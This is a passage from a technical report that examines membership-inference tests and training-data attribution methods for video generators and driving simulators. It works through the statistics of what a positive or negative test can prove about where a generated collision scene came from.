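*VidLeaks* checks for this problem by using a blind classifier to predict membership from embeddings of the original videos, without using the generators.

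| Model | Blind classifier | *VidLeaks*, labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 68.39% / 3.36% | 93.46% / 49.58% |
| Mira | 82.05% / 7.00% | 87.45% / 12.00% |
| InstructVideo | 75.27% / 2.38% | 98.04% / 45.00% |

For Mira, distribution shift could explain most of the result. The blind classifier's AUC is only about five points below the full attack's, and above the 77.66% the attack reached with queries alone. At a 1% false positive rate, the difference between 7% and 12% is about five videos out of 100.

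For AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, the gap is much larger. *VidLeaks* also argues that shift can't explain its scores, because its attack did worst on Mira, where the shift was greatest. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because it rests on only three models, which also differ in design and training.

*VidLeaks* describes the blind classifier's performance as an upper limit on how well dataset differences alone could separate members from non-members, but it is only a lower limit, because another classifier might do better. In CopyMark's CommonCanvas setup, for example, an embedding-based check found little difference between groups that an image-based classifier could separate well.

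The blind classifier also can't detect a shift that depends on the generator. A model trained on WebVid learns to produce videos that look like WebVid, so its output will probably resemble any WebVid video, even one it never trained on, more than a Panda-70M video. The keyframe score measures this resemblance. InstructVideo may add to the problem, because *VidLeaks* says its fine-tuning focused on animals. If the member videos show more animals than the Panda-70M videos do, a model specialized in animals could reproduce them better without remembering any of them.

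The effect of captions is as consistent with this explanation as with memorization. The attack on AnimateDiff worked better with machine-written captions than with the training captions. With queries alone, it identified 8.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate using the original captions, 12.6% using Gemini Pro's, and 31.0% using Doubao's. If the attack relied on a memorized link between a caption and its video, the original captions should work better, as they did for LoFIT. *VidLeaks* suggests that the newer captions contain more detail and so draw out more of what the model has memorized. But more detail could also help the generator imitate the look of a WebVid video it wasn't trained on.

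To settle this, someone would need to repeat the attack with WebVid videos that AnimateDiff and InstructVideo did not train on. Until then, the scores show that the attack can tell a model's training collection from another collection, but not how well it can identify particular videos.

### World models that play Atari games

The published test closest to a driving simulator uses video games. *Imagined Memorisation* (Ng, ICML 2026) audits DreamerV3 and IRIS, two game-playing agents that each learn a world model from recordings of play and then practice inside it.

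Ng tried three tests on four Atari games:

- **Reconstruction** compares the frames the model generates with those in the recording.
- **Loss** measures how well the model predicts what happens next, using the score it trained on.
- **Adversarial actions** measures how the model's output diverges when the tester supplies actions chosen to disrupt it.

The reconstruction test was almost perfect for IRIS on Ms. Pac-Man, with an AUC of 0.999 and a true positive rate of 98% at a 1% false positive rate. On the same trained model, the loss test flagged no members at that false positive rate. Ng gives the length of the generated sequences as 30 frames in one abstract and 45 in another. For DreamerV3 on the game Krull, the reconstruction test reached an AUC of only 0.682.

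Five of the eight loss evaluations were worse than random, with non-members tending to look more like members than the members did. Ng attributes this to the two groups of recordings coming from different ways of playing, which led to different parts of the games. Some situations are easier to predict than others, and Ng argues that this difference overwhelmed the loss test but not the pixel comparison. Ng concludes that these models store memorized content mainly in the decoder, the part that turns internal codes into pictures.

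The same mismatch could have inflated the reconstruction score. For example, the members might show play in the first maze of Ms. Pac-Man while many of the non-members show later mazes. A world model that had learned only the first maze would reconstruct it well and the later ones badly. The score would then separate the groups almost perfectly even if the model reconstructed new games in the first maze just as well as the ones it trained on, so it would not show that the model had memorized particular games.

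The poor loss results make this more plausible. If the mismatch had no effect and the loss carried no information, the scores should be close to 0.5. Scores below that suggest that the mismatch can push a test in the wrong direction, so it could also push another test in the right one. The adversarial-action test agreed with reconstruction on Krull, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but that only shows that the groups differ. If both tests used the same recordings, they shared the mismatch.

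To separate the two explanations, Ng could record many games using the same way of playing and hold out a random half from training as the non-members. If the AUC stayed near 0.999, the world model would clearly have memorized particular games. The abstracts mention no such control. Without one, the 0.999 is weak evidence that a world model can be used to identify its training recordings.

### Finding non-members for a driving simulator

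Anyone who tests a driving simulator will face the same problem. *VidLeaks* recommends taking non-members from footage recorded after the model's training ended, because it can't have been in the training data. But newer footage also shows newer cars, different cameras and changed streets. If the engineer compared the web clip of the van with dashcam videos from this month, the clip might stand out simply because it is older.

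A company that trains its own simulator can avoid this by setting aside a random part of its footage before training. This should be done by whole drives, because two clips from the same drive may show the same van seconds apart. Do and Alabi took a similar precaution when they tested differential privacy on photos of faces, keeping all the photos of each person on one side of the split. The company could then measure how well each attack works on its own simulator, and use a blind classifier to check that the training and held-out footage look alike.

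None of this helps much with a base model from another company, unless that company has also set data aside and will share it. The engineer can reduce the mismatch by choosing non-members from the same websites and years as the van clip, with similar cameras and crashes, but then has to be sure that the base model didn't train on those too.

For rare cases, there may also be too few comparable clips. *VidLeaks* reached an AUC of 88.66% on AnimateDiff with only three non-members for reference, but it used them only to put its two signals on a common scale. Setting a threshold for 1% false positives takes at least 100 non-members, and setting it reliably takes several hundred. The engineer could probably find that many videos of ordinary crossroads, but might struggle to find 100 clips outside the training data in which a van runs a stop sign and hits the car carrying the camera.

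## Can attribution trace a generated scene to the records behind it?

Attribution can identify groups of hundreds or thousands of training images whose removal changes what a small image generator produces. Nobody has shown that it can identify the single clip behind a generated video. It could still help the engineer with the van collision, because it can find clips that influenced the scene but don't resemble it, which a search for similar clips would miss.

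The engineer searched the driving footage and found no van running a stop sign, but the simulator may still have learned to generate one from some of the clips. Attribution would give the engineer a ranked list of clips to watch.

### The influence function

Retraining the simulator without each clip in turn would take a million training runs for a million clips. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate, for each clip, what would change if that clip were left out.

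The tester first measures the model's error in removing noise from the generated collision, as in a membership test. The gradient of this error, g_o, lists how fast the error changes with each of the model's parameters. The same calculation for a real training clip gives a second gradient, g_r.

The calculation also needs the Hessian, H, a curvature matrix that describes how the average gradient over all the training data changes when the parameters change. A parameter with high curvature is hard to shift because the rest of the training data constrains it.

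At the end of training, the gradients of all the records balance, so their average is zero. Suppose one record now gets a small extra weight, ε. This adds εg_r to the average gradient, and the parameters have to move until it is zero again. A move of Δθ changes the average gradient by HΔθ, so

εg_r + HΔθ = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹g_r

The error on the output then changes by g_o · Δθ. Removing a record from a training set of N is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/N, so it raises the error on the output by about

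(1/N) × (g_o · H⁻¹g_r)

The part in the second pair of brackets is the record's influence score. A high score means the model would fit the generated scene less well without that record.

An example with two parameters shows how the matrix changes the ranking. Suppose the gradient on the collision is (1, 1), clip A has the gradient (4, 0), and clip B has (0, 3). The curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Clip A scores 4/8 = 0.5 and clip B scores 3/1 = 3, so B matters more. Without the matrix, A would score 4 and B would score 3, which would wrongly rank A first.

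The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a modern generator it is far too large to compute, and inverting it would be even harder. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model with about 1.4 billion parameters. That model's matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries and take up 4 million terabytes at two bytes per entry.

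The derivation also assumes that training has converged and that removing a record changes the parameters only slightly. Large networks usually stop training before converging, so even the full matrix would give only an estimate.

### What replaces the curvature matrix

The simplest alternative is to leave out the matrix and compare the two gradients directly. Wu and colleagues' method does this, so it is subject to the kind of error in the example above.

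TRAK and D-TRAK, two widely used methods, instead compress every gradient with a random projection and build a much smaller matrix from the results. If each gradient shrinks to 16,384 numbers, the matrix has about 268 million entries and fits on one graphics chip. But the projection distorts the similarities between gradients.

A third approach, called Kronecker factoring, splits the curvature matrix by layer and approximates each layer's part with two small matrices. One describes the signals that enter the layer, and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 10¹² entries. The two small matrices have 2 million in total.

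In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) use Kronecker factoring but question whether to measure the error at all. Suppose a model predicts a noise value 1 too high, and after a record is removed from its training data, predicts it 1 too low. The squared error is 1 in both cases, although the prediction has moved by 2 and the generated image may look different. Their method, TID, estimates the change in the prediction instead. When they tested it by retraining image generators on three datasets, it beat the best unlearning method on two.

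All these methods need a gradient for every training record, usually at several noise levels. Liu and colleagues say this can take nearly as much compute as training the model.

### Unlearning, patches and embeddings

Unlearning reverses the question. The tester makes the model forget the generated image and checks which training images it now handles worse. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe their earlier version of this, Attribution by Unlearning or AbU, as one step and one comparison:

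θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹g_o

score = error on the record with θ′ − error on the record with θ

α is the step size, and F, the Fisher information matrix, replaces the curvature matrix. For a small step, the score is approximately (α/N) × (g_r · F⁻¹g_o), which is the influence function with the two gradients swapped. The tester therefore needs to make the model forget only one image, and can then measure the error on every training image without computing its gradient. But the tester must go through the whole training set again for each generated image.

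An unlearning step can easily do too little or wreck the model. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, keep training the model on its original data while it forgets the generated image. They stop once its error on that image reaches 95% of an untrained network's error. They call the method MUCS and score each training image by

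(new error − old error) / (new error + old error)

An increase in error from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09, because the second image was already hard for the model. Serrà and colleagues also use the same random noise for both errors and for every training image. When they used different noise, accuracy fell by 19%, more than for any other change they tried.

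Patch-based scores don't use the model at all. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, build on the equations by Kamb and Ganguli that predict a generator's output from small patches of its training images. They add noise to a generated image, cut it into patches and compare each patch with every patch in the training set. A training patch u gets a weight for the noisy patch x of

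w(u) = e^(−|x − au|²/2s²) / (the same expression summed over all training patches)

where a is the strength of the remaining image and s is the strength of the noise. If three training patches have squared distances of 2, 4 and 10 and s is 1, their weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%. A training image's score adds up the weights of its best 100 patches for each position in the generated image and averages over five noise levels.

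Because the method never uses the model, it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues call it a principled guess about how the data influenced the image. The method does show which part of a training image matched which part of the output, so the engineer could look up the van's patches separately from the church's. But the test used small still images, and patches of a single frame don't show how a van moves.

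The fastest option is to train a small network to imitate a slow method. Wang and colleagues improved AbU with Kronecker factoring to make AbU+. They generated 5,000 images, found the 10,000 most similar training images for each, and ranked them with AbU+. They then trained a network to turn each image and its caption into a vector, so that a generated image's vector is close to those of the training images AbU+ ranked highly. Attribution then takes only a nearest-neighbor search.

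Preparing the rankings takes a lot of computation. AbU+ needs 2.28 hours to score 100,000 images, so scoring 10,000 images 5,000 times would take more than 1,000 hours on one chip, assuming the time is proportional to the number of images. Any mistakes in AbU+'s rankings also carry over to the network. Because the network learns only the order of the training images, it can't show whether one image dominated or a thousand contributed equally.

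### Leave-K-out tests

To check a ranking, researchers remove the K highest-ranked records, retrain the model from scratch and generate the image again from the same noise and prompt. If the ranking is accurate, the image should change more than when they remove K random records.

Zhao and colleagues removed the top 1,000 training images for each of 60 generated images. For faces from the CelebA dataset, the median pixel distance between the original and the new image was 14.38 with their patch method, 13.18 with D-TRAK and 10.30 with CLIP similarity. The patch method, which does not use the model, did slightly better on this measure than D-TRAK, which uses the model's gradients. D-TRAK did slightly better when the researchers measured the change with CLIP instead of pixels.

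The CelebA training set contained only 5,000 images, and the test removed 1,000 of them each time. A large change shows that the removed group mattered, but not which face in it was responsible.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing random records. They trained models on 64 random halves of the data and checked whether the scores of the images in each half predicted how well that half's model fitted a generated image. Perfect prediction would give 100%. For generated CelebA faces, the patch method reached 13.9%, D-TRAK 16.8% and CLIP similarity 3.0%. Serrà and colleagues consider this measure too unreliable to use and accept only leave-K-out tests.

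Wang and colleagues ran leave-K-out tests on a text-to-image model trained on about 100,000 captioned photos. The table shows, in thousandths, how much the error on the generated image rose after retraining.

| Method | Time per image | Storage | Top 500 removed | Top 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| DINO similarity | 11.6 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 |
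| TRAK | 3.76 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| Trained embedding | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |

After subtracting the effect of random removal, the trained embedding had about three quarters of AbU+'s effect at K = 500 and took less than 20 milliseconds. DINO similarity, which needs no attribution, had just over half of AbU+'s effect. D-TRAK stored more data than the 19 gigabytes of training photos, but it changed the pixels of the regenerated images more than AbU+ did, so the best method again depends on how the tester measures change.

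Serrà and colleagues tested more attribution methods on three sets of images. For each of 20 generated images, they selected the 2% of the training data that a method ranked highest. They removed these selections together, up to 40% of the data, and repeated this six times. Their AUC is the chance that an image changes more after this removal than after random removal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Artworks | Captioned photos | Minutes per captioned photo |
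|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 56.5 |
| DAS (gradients) | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 113.9 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 101.1 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.3 |
| AbU (unlearning) | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 87.9 |

MUCS had a large lead on the simplest images. On captioned photos, the most complex of the three sets, CLIP similarity did almost as well with a small fraction of the computation. Driving video is more complex still, so a method that needs much more computation may not beat a good search there.

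AbU did well in Wang and colleagues' test but hardly better than chance in Serrà and colleagues' test. There, it tended to rank the same training images highly whatever the output. Between 26% and 40% of the top-ranked images for one output were also top-ranked for another, compared with 2% for images chosen at random. Serrà and colleagues tuned AbU's settings only on CIFAR-10 and used a different type of generator, which may be why it failed. A method that works on one model may not work on another, so the engineer would have to test it again on the simulator.

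Even the methods that passed this test mostly ranked different records highest. On the artworks, MUCS and D-TRAK shared 36% of their top-ranked records, and MUCS and CLIP similarity shared about 20%. Combining the rankings of seven methods raised the AUC on captioned photos from 0.757 to 0.801 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.834.

### Why retraining and redundancy blur the result

Retraining changes a model even if the removed records had nothing to do with the output. In Wang and colleagues' test, removing 500 random photos raised the error by 3.51, and removing 4,000 raised it by 3.47. Almost all of the increase must come from the retraining itself, since removing eight times as many photos did not raise the error further. The generated image came from the original model, so any other model is likely to fit it less well.

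This background effect accounts for 60% of the 5.83 that AbU+ reached with 500 photos removed. The remaining 40% is clear when averaged over 110 generated images, but for a single image it could easily be lost in the variation between training runs. Removing a single photo would have an even smaller effect.

Redundant records cause a different problem. When Serrà and colleagues removed 40% of the training images at random and retrained the model, the same starting noise still produced strikingly similar images, so almost any individual record was replaceable. Similarly, Dai and Gifford found that leaving out one artist hardly changed an image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks.

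Suppose 600 clips in the driving footage show vehicles failing to stop at a junction, and any 100 of them would be enough to teach the simulator to generate this behavior. If the engineer removes the 500 highest-ranked clips and retrains, the van may still run the stop sign. The ranking would then fail the test, even if all 500 clips were correctly chosen. If the engineer removes all 600, the collision may disappear, but no individual clip caused it.

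Influence functions handle duplicates more easily than exact retraining does. Two copies of a crash have nearly the same gradient, so both get a high score, and a leave-K-out test can remove them together.

The engineer can reduce the retraining noise by training several models for each removal and averaging the results. This takes little compute for tiny image generators, but even one extra training run may take too much for a simulator with billions of parameters.

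### Attributing one factor at a time

A single ranking of the training data can miss some sources of a recombined scene. For the van collision, the top-ranked clips might all show the crossroads but include no vehicles that fail to stop.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, tested this with colored shapes. They trained an image generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. They then asked it for red triangles and tried to trace the color and the shape separately. Their method, CADT, works like this for color:

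1. Take a noisy version of the generated red triangle.
2. Run the model on it twice, once with the label "red triangle" and once with "blue triangle".
3. Subtract the model's internal signals in the second run from those in the first. Anything related to the triangle shape mostly cancels, which leaves the effect of the color.
4. Repeat this at several stages of noise removal, and record how strong the difference is and how its direction changes.
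5. Do the same for every training image, and rank the images by how closely their pattern matches.

To trace the shape, the tester compares "red triangle" with "red circle" instead.

On average, 94% of the ten highest-ranked images for color were red, and 92% of those for shape were triangles. D-TRAK, which produces one ranking for the whole image, got the color right nearly every time, but only 1% of its top ten were triangles. Its lists must have been almost entirely red circles. An engineer who relied on them would have found the source of the color but wrongly concluded that the triangle had no source.

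Zhang and colleagues got weaker results on paintings. With five styles of art in the training data, 89% of the training images in CADT's top ten matched the generated picture's style, but only 15% matched its object. The best of the other methods reached 3% for objects. These results are probably more relevant to street scenes than those for simple shapes, because a van in a street is more like an object in a painting than a triangle on a blank background.

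The precision figures also count any image with the right label as correct. In the test with shapes, every red circle counts as a source of the color, whether or not removing it would change the red triangle. Zhang and colleagues list stronger causal tests as future work.

Driving simulators partly suit this method because engineers already control many factors separately. If an engineer placed the van with a three-dimensional box, they could run the model on the same noisy scene with and without the box, then look for training clips with a similar difference. Weather labels would work the same way. But if the simulator added the van without an input specifying it, the engineer has no input to change.

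### Motive and the motion in a video

Researchers made most attribution methods for still images. Wu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built Motive to attribute motion in video generators. It has five steps:

1. A tracking program measures how far each pixel moves between frames.
2. Motive scales these distances to between 0 and 1 within each clip and shrinks the result to the size of the model's latent code. This is the motion mask.
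3. It multiplies the model's error at each point by the mask, so that still backgrounds hardly count.
4. It calculates the gradient of the masked error, corrects for the number of frames and compresses the gradient from 1.4 billion numbers to 512.
5. It compares the compressed gradient of a query video with that of each training clip, using cosine similarity.

To save time, Motive calculates the error at only one noise level and uses the same random noise for every clip.

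Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy these shortcuts lose, using a correlation that is 100% when two rankings have the same order and 0% when they are unrelated. The ranking from 512 numbers correlated 74.7% with the ranking from full gradients. With 128 numbers the correlation was 46.9%, and with 2,048 it was only 76.1%, so storing more than 512 hardly helps. Using one noise level instead of ten gave a correlation of 66%. If the two errors were independent, the correlation after both shortcuts would be about 0.75 × 0.66, or roughly 50%.

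Attribution from the full gradients is also only an estimate, because Motive leaves out the curvature matrix. The correlations therefore measure how well Motive approximates that slower estimate, not how often it finds the real source.

Clip length caused a more basic error. Before correction, the scores had a 78.0% correlation with clip length, so the list had mostly long clips at the top. A tester could easily miss this error, because the list would still look like a ranking by influence. Wu and colleagues converted every clip to 81 frames, which reduced the correlation by 54% but didn't remove it. Afterward, the top clips for a floating object showed waves, surfing and other things that float.

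In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues drew fine-tuning clips for two versions of the open video model Wan from sets of 10,000. Fifty query videos showed ten kinds of motion, such as rolling, bouncing and free fall. Motive ranked the clips for each query, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 10% that ranked highly for the most queries. They measured the results partly by dynamic degree, a benchmark score for how much motion the generated videos contain.

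| Clips used to fine-tune Wan | Dynamic degree, smaller model | Dynamic degree, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| Random 10% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| All 10,000 | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| Top 10%, without motion masks | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Top 10%, Motive | 47.6% | 48.3% |

Seventeen people also compared pairs of videos. They preferred Motive's version to the original model's in 74.1% of comparisons, and to the version fine-tuned on random clips in 58.9%. They preferred Motive's version to the one without motion masks in 46.9% of comparisons and the one without masks in 33.1%, with the rest tied.

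Average motion was only 4.3% higher in the top tenth of Motive's ranking than in the bottom tenth, so the method didn't simply rank clips by how much movement they contained.

These results show that Motive can find a set of clips that improves a kind of motion when a model trains on them, but not that it can find the clip a generated video came from. Wu and colleagues used query videos from Veo 3, a Google model, rather than from the models they studied. They suggest using a model's own faulty videos as queries in future work, which is what the engineer needs. On average, 24% of the top 100 clips for one kind of motion were also in the top 100 for another.

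The motion masks would need changes for driving footage because the camera moves. If a roadside wall moves 60 pixels between frames and the van moves 15, the wall gets a weight of 1 and the van only 0.25. Motive would then mostly attribute the movement of the wall. Wu and colleagues give less weight to clips in which everything moves by the same amount, but this may not fix the problem, because a forward-facing camera makes nearby objects appear to move much faster than distant ones. The engineer would first have to subtract the car's own movement, as with the motion score in a search.

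Motive also gives each clip a single score, so two seconds of a collision can have little effect on the score of a long clip of otherwise ordinary driving. And it does not account for guidance, the setting that strengthens a prompt's effect during generation.

### The cost for a whole training set

Calculating the gradients for 10,000 clips took about 150 hours, or 54 seconds per clip, on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip. Motive can reuse the stored gradients, so each further query takes about 54 seconds, almost all of it spent calculating the query's own gradient.

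The table extends these figures to larger collections. It assumes five-second clips, one noise level, and a computing time of 54 seconds per clip for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, increasing in proportion to the number of parameters. The larger model has 15 billion parameters, like GAIA-3. The storage figures assume 512 numbers per clip at two bytes each.

| Collection | Clips | A100 hours, 1.4 billion parameters | A100 hours, 15 billion parameters | Storage |
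|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive's experiment | 10,000 | 150 | 1,600 | 10 MB |
| 21,000 hours of driving | 15 million | 224,000 | 2.4 million | 15 GB |
| Pretraining collection | 300 million | 4.5 million | 48 million | 307 GB |

With 1,000 chips, processing the driving footage would take about nine days for the smaller model and about three months for the larger one. Processing the pretraining collection would take about six months and more than five years, respectively. A large AI company could afford the computation, but would have to repeat it for each new version of the simulator because the gradients depend on the model's parameters.

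The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Using ten noise levels instead of one would multiply the computing time by about ten, while newer chips and better code would reduce it. Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, found that choosing noise levels more carefully gives equally steady gradients for attribution with a third to half of the compute.

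One way to reduce the compute is to search for the 100,000 clips most similar to the scene and run attribution only on those, which would take about 1,500 chip-hours for the smaller model. But the search would discard any influential clip that looks different from the scene, and attribution was meant to find such clips. Another way is to use a fast method that imitates a slow one. Liu and colleagues' fast version of TID needs 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute per query than TID and keeps most of its accuracy on small image generators.

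As the collection of clips grows, keeping attribution accurate is harder than keeping up with the computation. Once gradients are compressed to 512 numbers, even unrelated clips have some similarity by chance. If their full gradients were at right angles, the highest chance similarity would be about 0.17 among 10,000 clips and about 0.26 among 300 million. A clip with a true similarity of 0.2 would probably stand out in the smaller collection, but many unrelated clips would rank above it in the larger one.

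Nobody has checked attribution with leave-K-out tests on anything close to this scale. Wang and colleagues applied their embedding to Stable Diffusion, using 100,000 candidates for each image, drawn from a collection of 400 million. They tested only whether it reproduced the rankings of AbU+, because retraining Stable Diffusion for each test would have cost too much. Caption features were essential for matching those rankings, whereas picture features had worked better on the smaller model. Without retraining, they couldn't tell whether captions matter more in large models or AbU+ is less accurate there.

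## How sure can a tester be about one scenario?

A tester can sometimes show that a generated scene copies a particular training clip, but can almost never show that a scene has no source in the training data. If the suspected source belongs to a closed collection, even a positive membership test may make it only slightly more likely than not that the source was in the training data.

The van collision at the church crossroads shows how errors build up. The engineer first checks the simulator's inputs. If a colleague had placed the van with a box and set its path, there would be nothing to trace. Suppose instead that the inputs specified only the crossroads, the weather and the car's own actions, and the simulator generated the van.

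The engineer then searches for candidate matches and finds the crossroads in the driving footage, but no similar collision. On the web, the engineer finds the dashcam clip of a white van running a stop sign. The search could have missed a better match that looks different. The web clip could also match by coincidence, because many vans are white and many crossroads collisions are side impacts.

The next step is to find out whether each candidate was in the training data. The company can look up its own driving clips, but the base model's data is closed, so the web clip needs a membership test. That test can miss a clip that was in the data or flag one that wasn't.

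The tester then has to use attribution to show that the clip influenced the scene. Attribution may rank clips of the street above clips of collisions, and it can't single out one clip when hundreds have the same effect. It also can't replace the membership test. Gradient methods score any clip, including one the model never trained on, so a high score for the web clip wouldn't prove it was in the training data.

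The engineer can now choose a verdict for each part of the scene:

- **Memorized**: a known training record matches the decisive part more closely than unseen footage does.
- **Recombined**: every part has a known source, and the search would have found any record that contains them together.
- **Invented**: no training record supports the decisive part.
- **Undetermined**: the evidence meets none of these standards.

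The street has a source in the driving footage. The collision is undetermined, unless the membership test on the web clip can change that.

How far a tester gets through these steps depends on their access.

| Step | Developer with all the training data | Buyer of a pretrained model | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve candidates | All training footage | Own footage and the web | The web |
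| Establish membership | Lookup | Lookup for own footage, a test for the rest | A test, often using only finished videos |
| Attribute | All training footage | Own footage, with access to the model's weights | Usually impossible |

A buyer who has the weights can also run stronger membership tests, such as LoFIT. For video, Cha and colleagues needed only 24 passes through the network per clip, so access is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

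### What a positive test is worth

Suppose the engineer's test catches 12.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, as *VidLeaks* did on AnimateDiff with queries alone. To interpret the result, the engineer also needs a prior, the probability before the test that the clip was a member. They might put it at 10%, guessing that the base model's developer collected about a tenth of the dashcam clips on the web.

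Out of 1,000 clips like this one, 100 would then be members and 900 would not. The test would flag about 12.6 of the members and 9 of the others. The probability that a flagged clip is a member is therefore

12.6 / (12.6 + 9) = 58%

A negative result would only lower the probability of membership from 10% to 8.9%, because the test misses 87% of members.

| Probability before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
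|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 58% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 93% | 47% |
| 80% | 98% | 78% |

The prior matters at least as much as the test, and the engineer has mostly guessed it.

Testing many candidates makes a flagged clip even harder to trust. Suppose the engineer collects 1,000 web clips of vans running stop signs, and exactly one was in the training data. They should expect about 10 false alarms and a 1-in-8 chance of catching the real member, so most likely none of the flagged clips would be a member.

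The 1% false positive rate may also be too low for this clip. The rate applies to non-members picked without regard to what the simulator generates, but the engineer picked this clip because it looks like the simulator's output. A test like *VidLeaks* flags clips that resemble the output, so it would probably flag more than 1% of non-members chosen this way. To correct for this, the engineer would have to choose the comparison clips by the same kind of search.

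At a 10% prior, a positive result would be right only 22% of the time if the real false positive rate were 5%, and only 12% of the time if it were 10%. In Liang and You's three new setups, gradient-based attacks set to a 1% false positive rate actually flagged between 10% and 43% of fresh non-members.

A record may also have been in the training data without influencing the scene. If the engineer thinks that a training record this similar would have shaped the scene half the time, the 58% chance that the record was in the training data gives a 29% chance that it shaped the scene.

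### Why "invented" is the hardest verdict

To call the collision invented, the engineer has to rule out every training clip, including those nobody will let them see.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 30% chance that the collision has a source in the driving footage, a 30% chance that its only source is in the base model's data, and a 40% chance that it has none. They search the driving footage with a method that would find a source there nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing. The three possibilities now have weights of 3, 30 and 40, so the chance that the collision has no source is 40/73, or 55%. A perfect search would raise this only to 57%, because most of the remaining doubt comes from the base model's data, which the engineer can't search.

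An impossible movement, such as the van passing through a lamp post, doesn't prove that the simulator invented the scenario. No camera could have recorded that movement on a real street, but if the base model was trained on a broad collection of internet video, its training data very likely included cartoons and video games in which objects pass through each other.

The developer of the whole system can search all the training data, but still has to decide what counts as support for a scenario. If 600 training clips show vehicles failing to stop but none shows a vehicle hitting the camera car, a generated collision may be a reasonable extension of those clips or a new kind of event, and more searching won't settle which. The developer can fairly report "no match found", along with the share of planted matches that the same search catches.

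### The argument that nobody can know the false positive rate

The calculation for the web clip assumed that the engineer knows the test's false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it is impossible to know this rate for a large commercial model. They were writing about copyright disputes, in which a data owner wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on their data.

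The false positive rate for one clip is the chance that the test would flag the clip as memorized if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate requires training models without the clip. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the training data or the exact method, and they couldn't afford the training.

Testing other non-members doesn't measure the false positive rate for the target. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained without the target has a 50% chance of an unusually low error on it, while every other non-member has a high error. The measured false positive rate would be zero, but the real rate for the target would be 50%.

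They also reject three ways around the problem, two of which rely on the model's training cutoff. Using data published after the cutoff introduces distribution shift. Comparing data from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the shift, but this works only for material published around that date, and the developer may have stopped collecting from that source years earlier.

A third approach is to compare the published work with unpublished versions of it. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that use the name. Similarly, if the van clip went viral, news reports and compilations may have shown it, so a model could assign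 it a higher probability than altered versions without having trained on the original upload.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how near-copies in training data affect membership tests. They fine-tuned language models on news articles and set a test's threshold using models trained on neither the article being tested nor any near-copy of it. When the training data contained a near-copy but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as training data, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem. Paraphrases had much less effect. The test flagged 10% of the absent articles at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

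When near-copies of a record may exist, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only that the model was trained on the record or something close to it. That would be a serious limitation in a copyright case, but it matters less to the engineer, who wants to know whether the simulator learned from this collision, whichever upload it came from. However, a video of the same collision from another driver's camera may be more like a paraphrase than a near-copy, and the test could miss it.

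### Proofs that avoid the problem

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that don't require a model trained without the record. One is a canary, a random mark that the owner adds to the data before publishing it. Suppose the owner of a dashcam channel draws one of 1,000 random patterns and hides it in the corner of a video. Later, they measure the model's error on the video with each of the 1,000 patterns and rank the results. If the model never saw the video, the real pattern has no advantage, so

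false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of patterns and k is the lowest rank that counts as a positive. If the owner accepts the ten patterns with the lowest error, the rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The owner knows this without knowing anything about the training data, because they drew the pattern at random.

Watermarking spreads a similar random signal through the data. In text, for example, a secret key can make certain words slightly more common, and a model trained on the text also produces those words more often.

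Both methods require the owner to have prepared the video before the model trained on it, so neither can be used for the van clip. The remaining option is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the data. If a short prompt produces a long, distinctive copy, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, though they accept that nobody can count those outputs exactly.

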